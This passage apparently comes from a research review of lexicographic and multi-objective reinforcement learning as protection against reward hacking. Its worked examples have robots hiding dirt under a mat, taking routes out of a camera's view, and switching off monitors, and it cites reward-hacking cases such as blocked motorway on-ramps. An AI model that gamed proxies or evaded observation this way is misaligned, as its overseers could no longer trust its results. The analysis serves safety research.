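Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley built a test task called Space Traders around this difficulty. A spaceship must deliver goods to another planet and return with the payment. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tried several changes to Q-learning and to the rewards in tasks of this kind. They found that each approach had limitations and that noisy value estimates critically affected whether learning was stable.

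The courier's designers care about the average over many trips. If they cared about each trip separately, the tables would cause a different problem, which Vamplew and colleagues call *value function interference*. A table stores only the average vector for each action, so the agent would calculate the utility of that average, but the designers would want it to calculate the utility of each trip first and then take the average.

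In their example, utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, so its utility is always 9. The other always gives (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7. The first action is better, but its average outcome is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5.

Vamplew and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on this choice for 500 episodes, with 100 trials for each combination of settings. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Agents succeeded only at very high learning rates, presumably because the estimate then mostly reflects the latest outcome instead of the average. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that such rates would work in more complex random tasks.

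The same thing can happen in a deterministic environment. Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. In the first room, it can choose (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1). The best result in the second room is (8, −3, −3). The two actions in the first room have equal utility, so the agent picks between them at random, as Q-learning agents usually do with ties. Its table then shows the average, (7, −3, −3), for entering that room, so it enters the second room and gets 7 instead of 9. Breaking ties consistently reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

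Interference affects thresholds when outcomes are random. If an action led to the earlier mixture of games and exercises, the table would show an average of six topics mastered, which meets a threshold of six, even though 40% of pupils master none. No rule applied to the table can correct this mistake, because the average doesn't show how the results were spread.

### Adjusting the policy directly

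Policy gradient methods avoid some of these problems. They represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, and estimate how each parameter affects the return. The *gradient* is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the return fastest. Because these methods evaluate the policy as a whole, they don't need to look up the best action for each state in a table.

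Skalse and colleagues first maximise the true goal, then maximise the proxy while a Lagrange multiplier λ keeps the true-goal return from falling more than a small slack below the level reached. Doing this in sequence would be slow, so they run both stages together at different speeds. Each update changes the parameters by

(β₁ + λβ₂) g₁ + β₂ g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the true goal and the proxy. The learning rate β₁ is much larger than β₂, and λ adjusts at a speed in between. From the point of view of the slow process, the fast one has already finished. At any given moment, the agent is following a weighted sum of the two gradients, but the weights change during training to protect the true goal.

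The combined method provably inherits the guarantees of the algorithm it builds on. If that algorithm finds only a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, so does the ordered version. A version based on PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, provably converges to a global optimum, but the proof requires two-layer networks, and the remaining error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide. None of these methods guarantees safety during training.

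Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with three constrained methods on tasks with separate safety and reward objectives, ranking safety first. In a pole-balancing task, their value-based method earned the most reward among the safer methods, while their gradient methods were safer still but earned less. In a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based method was the safest but earned no reward. The gradient methods earned the most and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods.

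In the third task, driving through a busy intersection, every method incurred about the same collision cost as a random agent but still increased its reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. This behaviour is less reassuring when the first objective is the true goal and the second is a proxy, because an agent that makes no progress on the true goal will still optimise the proxy. The constraint only stops the true-goal return from falling below the level already reached, however low that is.

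Projection methods remove the part of the proxy's gradient that would harm the true goal. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the true goal's gradient is (1, 0), and the proxy's is (−1, 1). Following the proxy's gradient would lower the first parameter, which would hurt the true goal. The closest direction that does no immediate harm is (0, 1).

However, the promise of no immediate harm holds only for infinitely small steps. If the true-goal return curves downwards, any real step along (0, 1) lowers it slightly. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require the direction to stay a chosen angle inside the safe region. In the example, an angle of 10 degrees gives a direction of about (0.14, 0.80), which also improves the true goal slightly. Their algorithm works on the first objective that has not reached its threshold and uses this adjustment to protect the higher-priority objectives. They prove that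 it never reduces the protected objectives if the steps are small enough and every objective is smooth and concave, which the return of a neural-network policy generally is not.

In a maze task of a kind that thresholded Q-learning fails to solve, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another maze, where avoiding penalties along the way was the first objective, 7 of 10 did. So the method can solve such tasks, but not reliably. Tercan and Prabhu also found it sensitive to the choice of angle.

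Qiu and colleagues use the simpler projection without the extra angle, and compute it with a fast iterative method. Their main addition is a random schedule in which they draw a number N at each update and train the agent on only the N highest-priority objectives, so that the top ones aren't neglected.

Qiu and colleagues tested their method in a navigation task whose priorities were to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order. Over ten runs, only the full method learned to avoid the obstacle consistently. Its average return for reaching the goal was 427, compared with 714 for Tercan and Prabhu's method and 740 for the PPO version by Skalse and colleagues, both of which went through the obstacle. In a version with two goals, the agent trained without the random schedule scored 604 on the lower-priority goal and only 199 on the higher-priority one. Qiu and colleagues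 explain that early experience came mostly from around the lower-priority goal, which biased the gradients. An algorithm that ranks objectives correctly can therefore still learn the wrong priorities from poor data.

They also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright, then to move forward, then to save energy, and compared it with ordinary PPO trained on a weighted sum. Over five runs, the ordered agent scored 108 on forward movement, compared with 62 for the weighted-sum agent, and used less effort. But it scored lower on staying upright, 543 compared with 571. That difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but a strict ordering would rank the weighted-sum agent higher because staying upright comes first.

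Their convergence proof has a gap in the case that matters most. It limits the step size to at most

2 gᵢ · d / (Lᵢ ‖d‖²)

for each objective i, where gᵢ is its gradient, d is the chosen direction and Lᵢ measures how sharply the objective curves. When the proxy conflicts with the true goal, the projection places d exactly on the boundary of the safe region, so for at least one protected objective gᵢ · d is zero. The largest step covered by the proof is then also zero. The extra angle in Tercan and Prabhu's method avoids this.

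### How fast an ordering-based agent can learn

Convergence proofs show where training ends, but not how much regret the agent builds up on the way, meaning its total shortfall over all episodes. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (Hüyük and Tekin, 2019) studies regret in tasks with a single repeated choice. If the agent knows in advance, even approximately, the expected reward of the best option on each objective, its regret never exceeds a fixed limit. Without that knowledge, its regret keeps growing, but the average per choice falls towards zero.

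Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, prove what they describe as the first such guarantee for multi-objective reinforcement learning. For the objective with priority i, regret after K episodes is at most about

(1 + λ + … + λⁱ⁻¹) · √(d²H⁴K)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here H is the length of an episode, d is the number of features that describe each situation, and λ measures how strongly the objectives conflict. (It is not a Lagrange multiplier.) Four times as many episodes double the limit on total regret, so they halve the average loss. If λ is 3, the limit is four times as high for the second objective as for the first, and 13 times as high for the third.

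The guarantee assumes that the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear functions of the features. If this is only approximately true, with an error of ε, the bound on total loss gains a term proportional to εdH²K. Because this term grows linearly with the number of episodes, K, the bound on average loss per episode no longer falls to zero.

### Which faults belong to orderings

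The table separates the faults of value-based methods by rule, assuming that later rewards are discounted.

| Fault | Strict ordering | Threshold | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never reaches its goal | No | Yes | No |
| Good local choices give the wrong average | No | Yes | No |
| Averages hide differences between outcomes | No | Yes, if outcomes are random | No |
| Small errors overturn the true goal's priority or hide ties | Yes | Yes, below the threshold or close to it | Only if the weight is very large |
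| Overestimates make the true goal look satisfied | No | Yes | No |

The Bellman equation still holds under a strict ordering, which is why Skalse and colleagues can prove convergence when the slack is small enough. It fails under a threshold because the value of further progress depends on what the agent has already achieved, or on what might have happened instead. It can fail under other non-linear rules for the same reason.

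Strict orderings also avoid interference. Two outcomes tie only if they are equal on every objective, so mixing them changes nothing, and averaging does not change the result of an objective-by-objective comparison. Weighted sums avoid interference because, as Vamplew and colleagues point out, any mixture of two outcomes with the same weighted score also has that score.

Of the faults in the table, only sensitivity to small errors comes from strict ordering itself, and a weighted sum avoids it only at moderate weights. Suppose the proxy has a range of 10 points and the designers give the true goal a weight of 1,000 so that the sum behaves like a strict ordering. An error of 0.02 in the true-goal estimate then changes the score by 20 points, twice the proxy's full range.

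## What does each method do when the true goal is only partly observed?

The errors in the previous section came mostly from noisy estimates, which improve as the agent gathers experience. But missing rewards can cause a lasting error. If an agent records every unseen success as zero, it undervalues success however long it trains.

In a made-up example, a cleaning robot works in two rooms, A and B, with two units of dirt in each. It can deliver a unit to the bin or hide it under a mat. The true goal gives one point for each unit delivered. The proxy gives one point for each unit out of sight, minus a quarter point for each trip to the bin. If nobody sees a delivery, the robot's true-goal record shows zero.

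| Policy | True goal | Proxy | True goal recorded, camera in A | True goal recorded on average, 5% random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Deliver in A, hide in B | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Hide everything | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

### Fixed cameras and random checks

With a fixed camera in room A, the first two policies have the same true-goal record. A robot that ranks the true goal first treats them as tied, so it uses the proxy to choose between them and hides the dirt in B. With a weighted sum, the robot also hides the dirt in B. It delivers in A if the weight on the true goal is above 0.25, and at lower weights it hides everything. No weight makes it deliver in B, because the true-goal records of the first two policies don't differ.

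Random checks work much better. If a supervisor checks each unit with probability q, the three policies record 4q, 2q and 0 points on average. These are in the right order at any positive q, so a ranking with exact estimates selects full delivery even if the supervisor checks one unit in a thousand. In a weighted sum, delivering a unit instead of hiding it gains wq and loses 0.25, so the robot delivers only if

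w > 0.25 / q

With full coverage, any weight above 0.25 is enough, but at 5% coverage the weight must exceed 5. A designer who tuned the weight while watching every delivery would get a robot that hides everything once checks become rare.

The ranking's advantage depends on exact estimates, which are expensive when checks are rare. At 5% coverage, the two policies that deliver something differ by only 0.1 recorded points per episode. If the robot compares one episode of each, both records show zero about 74% of the time, and the proxy then favours hiding. For the difference between the averages to reach two standard errors, the robot needs about

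6(1 − q) / q

episodes of each policy. That is 114 episodes at 5% coverage and 594 at 1%.

A weighted sum needs even more episodes, because the proxy offsets part of the difference between the policies while the weight multiplies the noise. At 5% coverage, it needs about 203 episodes of each policy with a weight of 20, and 4,104 with a weight of 6.

Slack makes a ranking less sensitive to noise, but it can cause hiding again. With a slack of 0.1 on the recorded average, delivering only in A counts as a tie with delivering everything, and the proxy breaks the tie in favor of delivering only in A. This loses two points of the true goal. To allow only the same true loss as before, designers would have to shrink the slack in proportion to coverage, but estimates are also noisiest when checks are rare.

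A threshold set for the full true goal can be unreachable when only part of that goal is observed. Suppose the designers would accept two delivered units per episode and set the threshold at 2. At 5% coverage, the best policy records only 0.2 units per episode, so the robot never reaches the threshold and behaves as if it had a strict ordering. A constrained method with the same limit has no solution, and its Lagrange multiplier keeps rising.

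### When the true goal is a penalty

Missing observations have a different effect when the true-goal reward is negative. Suppose the robot has to move a cabinet and can't do so without scratching the floor. A scratch loses one true-goal point, but the record includes this penalty only if the camera captures the scratch. The robot can take the cabinet past the camera or take a longer route out of view. Both routes scratch the floor equally, but the longer one loses three proxy points.

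The recorded score on the true goal is −1 for the open route and 0 for the hidden route. Under a strict ranking, the robot therefore always takes the hidden route to evade the camera, however much proxy reward it loses. Under a weighted sum, it does so only if the true goal's weight is above 3. Strict priority helped when deliveries were rarely seen, but here it makes the robot waste effort on avoiding observation. A large weight has the same drawback, because the robot needs a weight above 5 to deliver dirt under 5% random checks, and any weight that large also makes it take the hidden route.

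Recording good results instead of bad ones removes this incentive. Suppose the camera gives one point for each cabinet moved without a scratch and zero for each one scratched. An unavoidable scratch then scores zero on both routes, so the proxy favours the open one. Adding a point to every move would change nothing if the camera saw them all, but here the robot gets the extra point only for moves the camera sees. The change still doesn't give the robot a reason to be careful out of sight.

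Limits on recorded harm also become looser as coverage falls. At 5% coverage, a limit of one recorded scratch per shift allows 20 real ones on average.

An agent can have reasons to turn off its monitor other than evading oversight. In the treasure-chest test by Kazemipour and colleagues, the agent loses 0.2 points for each step it is monitored, so the best policy is to switch the monitor off if it starts on. The agent gains nothing by hiding its mistakes, because unseen rewards still count towards its return.

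### Filling in the missing rewards

If designers know the chance of seeing each reward, they can divide every recorded reward by that chance. At 5% coverage, each recorded delivery then counts as 20 points, and the three policies average 4, 2 and 0 again. The weighted sum needs a weight of only 0.25, and a slack of 0.1 is harmless if the estimates are accurate. But the correction also multiplies the noise by 20, so the robot still needs 114 episodes of each policy.

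The robot can learn faster if it knows which units the supervisor checked, because it can then average only those results. In this example, every delivery is worth one point, so a single check is enough to learn that value. At 5% coverage, getting the first check takes 20 deliveries on average, or five episodes in which the robot delivers every unit.

A correction based on average coverage can fail if coverage varies. Suppose the supervisor checks 10% of units in A and 1% in B, but the designers divide everything by the average of 5.5%. A delivery then seems worth about 1.8 points in A and 0.18 in B. At a weight of 1, a robot using a weighted sum delivers in A and hides in B. A ranking with exact estimates still selects full delivery, because both values are positive. With the fixed camera, coverage in B is zero, so no deliveries there are observed and division can't correct the estimate.

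A learned reward model can cover such gaps by generalising from one place to another. If the robot has tried delivering and hiding in A, it can predict that the same actions are worth 1 and 0 in B. Mohammedalamen and Bowling obtained near-optimal behaviour this way in some formally unsolvable tasks. The prediction may be wrong if B differs from A in a way that matters to the designers. Such an error is especially harmful when the true goal is ranked strictly above the proxy, because the robot will give up any amount of proxy reward for a true-goal gain that exists only in the model. A weighted sum limits how much proxy reward the robot will give up for such a gain.

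*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns several reward models at once, training each on a different teacher's comparisons of pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour. It then trains a set of policies on different weighted sums of the predicted rewards and lets people choose among them. The agent has no access to the true rewards. On four simulated control tasks, LEMUR came closer than the other methods to an agent that did have access to them.

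This is encouraging evidence that an agent can learn separate objectives from comparisons. But the teachers' preferences are weighted sums of the environment's full reward vector, so no part of the reward is hidden from them. An evaluator who sees a clean floor but misses the dirt under the mat would train a model that rewards hiding dirt. LEMUR also uses weighted sums, so it doesn't test whether ranking the objectives would work better when the learned rewards contain errors.

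Kazemipour and colleagues treat a reward that the agent can never see as the lowest possible. This pessimism works for the cabinet. The robot assumes that the hidden route also loses a point, so the routes tie on the true goal, and the open one scores higher on the proxy. But pessimism can't rank actions whose rewards are all unseen, so it doesn't stop the robot from hiding dirt in B. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the robot assumes that delivering and hiding in B are both worth zero, and hiding again scores higher on the proxy.

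Designers could instead give proxy credit only for verified deliveries. Under 5% random checks, a delivery then earns on average 0.05 true-goal points and 0.0375 proxy points, while hiding earns nothing on either. Delivery therefore scores higher than hiding under a ranking and at any non-negative weight on the true goal. Slack causes no problem either, because the proxy now also scores delivery above hiding.

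This gating fails differently with the fixed camera. Nobody can verify a delivery in room B, so the robot earns nothing there by delivering dirt or hiding it, and has no reason to do either. If it still loses a quarter of a point for each trip to the bin, it will leave the dirt in room B where it is.

### Optimising against the worst plausible true goal

Another approach needs no true-goal rewards during training. *Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, and the approach relies on this correlation. The correlation tends to break down when training takes the agent into situations that the base policy rarely reaches, so the approach limits how far the agent can move from that policy.

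Let r be the correlation under the base policy. Let g be the agent's gain on the proxy over the base policy, and x its gain on the true goal, both in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. Then

x ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

Here χ² measures how differently the agent and the base policy behave. It is the average, over the agent's own behaviour, of how often the agent produces each state-action pair divided by how often the base policy does, minus 1. The bound covers only policies whose state-action pairs all occur under the base policy.

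Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward with correlation r and find the one that would be worst for the agent. The agent then maximises its return under that reward. Their bound is

x ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

For example, a human cleaner might decide separately what to do with each unit of dirt, delivering 80% of units, leaving 19% where they are and hiding 1%. A unit left in place adds nothing to either reward. The correlation between the proxy and the true goal is then about 0.94.

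| Policy | Proxy gain g | χ² | First bound | Second bound | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Hide everything | 1.32 | 99 | −2.07 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

Hiding has the higher proxy score, but the second policy hides units 100 times as often as the cleaner does, so both bounds rank hiding far below delivery. The robot can then choose delivery without observing any true-goal rewards. This depends on the base policy rarely exploiting the proxy. If the cleaner delivered 70% of units, left 10% and hid 20%, the correlation would fall to about 0.15, and the bounds would be much less informative.

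In practice, a neural network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's, and the training system uses the network's output to estimate χ² and penalise the agent. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, who developed the first bound, tested this in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. An agent trained on speed alone blocked motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. In the glucose simulation, the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin over the patient's health. The table gives median true rewards over five runs; higher is better.

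| Environment | Proxy alone | Base policy | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every environment. It closed more than 80% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11% in the pandemic task, where the proxy omitted the political cost of some decisions.

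The two approaches are equivalent in the language-model task, but in the other tasks, comparing only the probabilities of actions, as language-model training usually does, was less effective. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the base policy under this comparison, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

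These results are somewhat optimistic because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty strength can't be chosen this way when the true reward is unknown. They instead chose the assumed correlation that gave the best worst-case return. This correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Across the same five environments, they report better worst-case returns than the earlier method and competitive true and proxy returns.

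The comparison somewhat favours the paper's method, which trains agents to maximise the same worst-case return that the comparison measures. The paper also excludes trajectories that leave the base policy's range, at which point the guarantee no longer applies. Part of the improvement comes from training the comparison network more thoroughly, since the earlier method also improved with that change. A broader test on the traffic and pandemic tasks drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation. The paper's main method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

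A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when those features were the right ones, but did worse when the true reward included features missing from training. This is the omitted-attribute problem again, because a worst case over known features does not protect a feature that nobody has listed.

Neither method gives the agent a separate objective for the true goal, but occasional observations of the true goal could still help designers estimate r. Random checks on the human cleaner would work for this, but a camera in room A would not if the cleaner hides dirt only in room B.

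### Rewards after deployment

Some multi-objective agents still need to receive rewards after training ends. With a single reward in an unchanging environment, an agent that has stopped learning can follow its policy without further reward. But an agent that uses a threshold or another non-linear rule often has to track the total reward it has received. Vamplew and Foale explain that it then needs the reward signal to update this total.

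In one example, an agent tries to maximize the lower of its two objective totals in each episode. Its first action earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. It can then choose the opposite reward, which brings both totals to 4. An agent that sees its first reward always scores 4.

Suppose the designers replace the reward signal with a reward model after training. The model predicts the average first reward, (2, 2), which never occurs. The agent has no experience of that total and cannot tell which objective is behind. It chooses correctly half the time and averages a score of 2. A different first action would have led to a certain total of (3, 3) and a score of 3, so the old policy is no longer the best.

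Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that designers who expect rewards to be missing after deployment also use the reward model during training, so that the agent can learn to take the safer option. Building the model is easier than inferring a reward from human preferences, because the designers have examples of the true rewards from training. But an agent without the true reward still scores 3 instead of 4.

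If a rule applies to averages over many episodes, the agent's running total should already use predicted rewards, so the same model can continue after deployment. The running total is unnecessary for a weighted sum, for a strict ordering with discounting in every entry, and in some special cases, such as when only the last step of an episode earns a reward.

Thresholded agents can also fail to recognize that they have met their threshold if the reward signal remains but has gaps. Suppose the cleaning robot may pursue the proxy only after delivering four units, and it counts unseen deliveries as zero. If it sees only 5% of deliveries, its running total after four deliveries averages 0.2, so it will almost always keep working as if it had not met the threshold.

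### A ranking built from weights

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies ranked objectives to corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. In each round of his model, an assistant can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Neither the assistant nor the person sees the full state of the world.

The assistant has five objectives, in order of priority:

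1. Wait for approval.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that permanently remove future options.
5. Earn the task reward, which lies between −B and B.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights, they must fall in size from first to last and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

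α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c|

Here |c| is presumably the smallest non-zero penalty for restricting future options. The last condition is the earlier rule that a weight must exceed P/δ, since the task reward has a range of 2B. If B is 1 and |c| is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. If |c| is 0.01, the fourth weight must exceed 200.

Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that the best policy for a single round always waits for approval, preserves the off switch, tells the truth and minimises its impact before pursuing the task. The expected task reward is also non-negative if switching off is not harmful on average and the person switches the assistant off whenever its action looks worse than doing nothing.

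The theorem allows the world to be partly hidden but assumes that the assistant maximises the correct values of all five objectives, unlike the two-room example, where rewards are missing. Evaluators can easily observe whether the assistant waited, but whether it told the truth may depend on facts that no evaluator can see. If evaluators detect only 5% of lies and score the rest as true, the expected penalty for lying falls to 5% of its intended size. The third weight would then have to be 20 times as large to have the same effect.

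A second theorem allows for errors and bounds the chance that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step. The abstract describes the errors as mean-squared, which would allow rare large mistakes, but the theorem limits the largest error over all possible histories. Therefore, if missing observations would let even one lie pass as the truth, the error in the total is 2α₃. The bound on the probability of failure then exceeds 4, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

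The result for several rounds has much stricter conditions. The safety margins must exceed

ε₀ = 2Mγ / (1 − γ)

where M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. To meet this condition, the second, third and fourth weights must each exceed ε₀, and the first must exceed 2ε₀. M is then greater than 5ε₀, which is possible only if the discount factor γ is below 1/11. A reward two steps away would then count for less than 1% of its value. Larger weights don't help, because they increase both sides of the condition.

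The bound also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. At γ = 0.09, it multiplies the errors by about 17,000 over five rounds and by almost 3 billion over ten. The guarantee of net benefit holds only if the expected task reward is at its maximum in every safe history and there is no error.

Nayebi says the main remaining challenge is estimating the five objectives accurately, and that under his design the risk of reward hacking depends on data coverage and evaluation quality. For the task reward, he suggests an ordinary score learned from human or AI feedback. That score is itself a proxy, so guaranteeing a non-negative task reward would not ensure that the assistant achieves what its users want. The higher-priority objectives would protect people's ability to stop the assistant, but people would still have to notice when the score no longer matched the true goal.

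## What happened when the methods were compared in simulated environments?

The calculations for the two-room robot predict that a ranking will do better than a weighted sum under rare random checks if its estimates are accurate enough, and that both will fail under a fixed camera. No published experiment appears to test this directly, by varying how much of the true goal the agent sees and comparing the two methods at each level. In most existing experiments, the agent sees either all of the true goal or none of it. These experiments still provide evidence on how the methods behave in training and on what designers must know before a separate objective helps.

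### Ethical limits in a survival game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared four training methods in Craftax, a computer game in which an agent gathers resources, develops technology and tries to survive in a randomly generated world. They set up three dilemmas in which breaking an ethical rule was meant to raise the game score:

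- In No Killing, the agent must not kill cows, bats or snails, although they are easy food. It can farm instead.
- In Sustainability, the agent may harvest eight units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, the agent must not kill a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

The game score is the proxy, and avoiding violations is the part of the true goal that the score omits. A detector checks every step and deducts 10 points from a separate ethical reward when it finds a violation. The agent therefore sees this part of the true goal in full.

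The simplest method adds the penalty to the game score, and in some versions also ends the episode after one violation or after four. The weighted sum keeps the two rewards separate and tries five weights on the ethical one, from 0.1 to 10. The Lagrangian method limits average violations per episode to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The remaining method applies a threshold within each episode, using the utility

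u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) · R − cv

where R is the game score, v is the number of violations, k is the number allowed and c is a charge for each violation. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) works as a switch that is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 once it exceeds it. With a budget of one, a charge of 1 and a game score of 35, the utility is 35 for no violations, 33.9 for one and −1.9 for two.

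After each step, the agent receives the change in u as its reward. If it has 20 points and has already killed one creature, a second kill gives it an immediate reward of about −21, and points it earns later add almost no reward. The agent also sees its running totals, because the best action depends on whether it has used up its budget.

Singh and colleagues describe this utility as a smoothed thresholded lexicographic ordering. It is still a single number, so it allows trade-offs that a strict ordering would forbid. In an episode worth 35 points, a 1% risk of exceeding the budget lowers expected utility by about 0.35 points, so the agent will accept that risk for any larger gain. Within the budget, the utility is a weighted sum that subtracts one point per violation.

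Singh and colleagues carried out 183 training runs of a billion steps each, three per setting. They then tested each setting over about 2,400 episodes, using the detector only to count violations.

An agent with no ethical penalty scored 37.1 on average and killed a passive creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Each of the four methods could bring violations close to zero, but with scores five or six points lower. When Singh and colleagues plotted mean score against mean violations, all four methods lay on the same frontier. They expected this because some weighted sum can reach any point on that frontier. If a method appeared to beat the weighted sums there, they would suspect that the weighted sums had been tuned badly.

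The methods differed in how they spread violations across episodes. The table compares three agents with similar scores in No Killing.

| Method | Mean score | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode threshold, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
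| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The worst tenth is about 240 episodes. For the per-episode agent, about 10 of those had two kills and the rest had one, which gives the average of 1.04. This agent was far from harmless, since it used its budget in roughly half of its episodes. (Singh and colleagues give both 48% and 56%.)

### How much the threshold explains

The gap between 1.04 and 2.20 overstates the threshold's advantage. The weighted-sum agent committed about 1.8 times as many violations per step, so some of its bad episodes reflect a more permissive setting rather than a worse way of spreading violations. Singh and colleagues call the comparison generous to the weighted sum because that agent has the higher score, but on a shared frontier a higher score comes with more violations.

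The comparison might have been fairer if the study had also tested an ethical weight of 0.2. The first kill in an episode is worth about 2.5 points to the agent. If the game score has a weight of 1, an ethical weight of 0.1 subtracts 1 point per kill, and the next weight tested, 0.3, subtracts 3. A weight of 0.2 would have subtracted 2.

A better comparison is with a weighted-sum agent that scored 32.9 and averaged 1.18 violations in its worst tenth. The per-episode agent scored higher and still averaged fewer violations in its worst tenth. This is evidence that the threshold helps, though much less than the main table suggests.

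The per-episode agent might also have benefited from seeing its running totals, which the ordinary weighted-sum agent did not see. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a control that saw the same totals but used a weighted sum. It scored 32.5 and averaged 1.12 violations in its worst tenth, close to the ordinary weighted sum at a similar score, so the extra information alone did not reproduce the threshold's result. The control would be stronger evidence if it had also reached about 34.2, the score used in the main comparison.

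The difference from the Lagrangian agent is small but statistically significant, even with three runs per setting. However, the Lagrangian agent had a different task. Its limit was an average of 0.5 violations, and its reward did not require it to avoid a second kill in any particular episode. It had more than one violation in 1.3% of episodes, which is consistent with that limit.

Larger kill budgets did not raise the per-episode agent's score, although they rule out fewer policies. The agent scored 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2 with budgets of one, two and four kills. Singh and colleagues explain that most of the temptation lies in the first kill. That explains why the score didn't rise much, but not why it fell below the weighted sum's 35.3. The weighted-sum agent was penalized by the same amount per kill and rarely killed more than two creatures, so it would have scored about 34.4 under the utility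 with a budget of four, whereas the agent trained on that utility can have scored no more than 33.2.

The training method may account for part of this shortfall. The changes in utility add up to the utility of the whole episode only if the agent does not discount later rewards, but the main runs used a discount factor of 0.99. Singh and colleagues found that discounting lowered results by about three points in No Killing but improved them in Sustainability. Chance could also explain some of the shortfall, since there were only three runs.

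The gap was in the same direction in the Sustainability dilemma, but larger. At a score of about 34.5, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. It had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. The per-episode agent's two figures are inconsistent if all episodes are pooled, because if 10% of episodes had at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least two. Both figures can be correct as averages over training runs if one run caused most of the violations. One run did collapse in this dilemma, so the result is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. Proportional Force was not a useful comparison, because even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked from a distance.

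The Proportional Force dilemma exposed a problem with learned objectives. In one variant, Singh and colleagues fitted the utility to pairs of episodes that they had labelled with their own rule. None of the episodes from this dilemma had more than one violation. For a game score of 40, the fitted utility was −26.2 with one violation and −21.9 with three, so it ranked the worse episode higher. The same could happen to a true-goal model if inspections never found a serious violation.

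All the Craftax results depend on a detector that reports every violation during training. The per-episode agent also uses its running total as an input, so Vamplew and Foale's warning about rewards after deployment applies to it. If the detector were missing after deployment, the total would stay at zero and the agent might treat every kill as its first.

### A robot that never receives the true reward

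Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small test in which a robot can get the highest proxy score without earning any true reward. The robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four units of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy, which starts at 20 and can reach 24, is the number of squares that look clean to a sensor. The true reward is one point for each unit delivered to the bin.

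Delivering dirt takes more effort than covering it, but barely lowers the sensor reading. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered all the dirt ended with a sensor reading of 24.0 and a true reward of zero, while one that delivered dirt ended with a sensor reading of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6.

Osei trained one agent on changes in the sensor reading, plus a small bonus for moving towards dirt or the bin. After 500 episodes, the sensor read 23 and the true reward was zero. A second agent also lost two points each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying a unit. After 800 episodes, its sensor reading was also 23, but it had delivered two of the four units.

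This penalty is a weighted sum of the proxy and a cost, with a fixed weight of 2. Osei points out that the agent never receives the true reward. But the cost contains the same information, because of an identity that follows from counting what happens to each unit of dirt:

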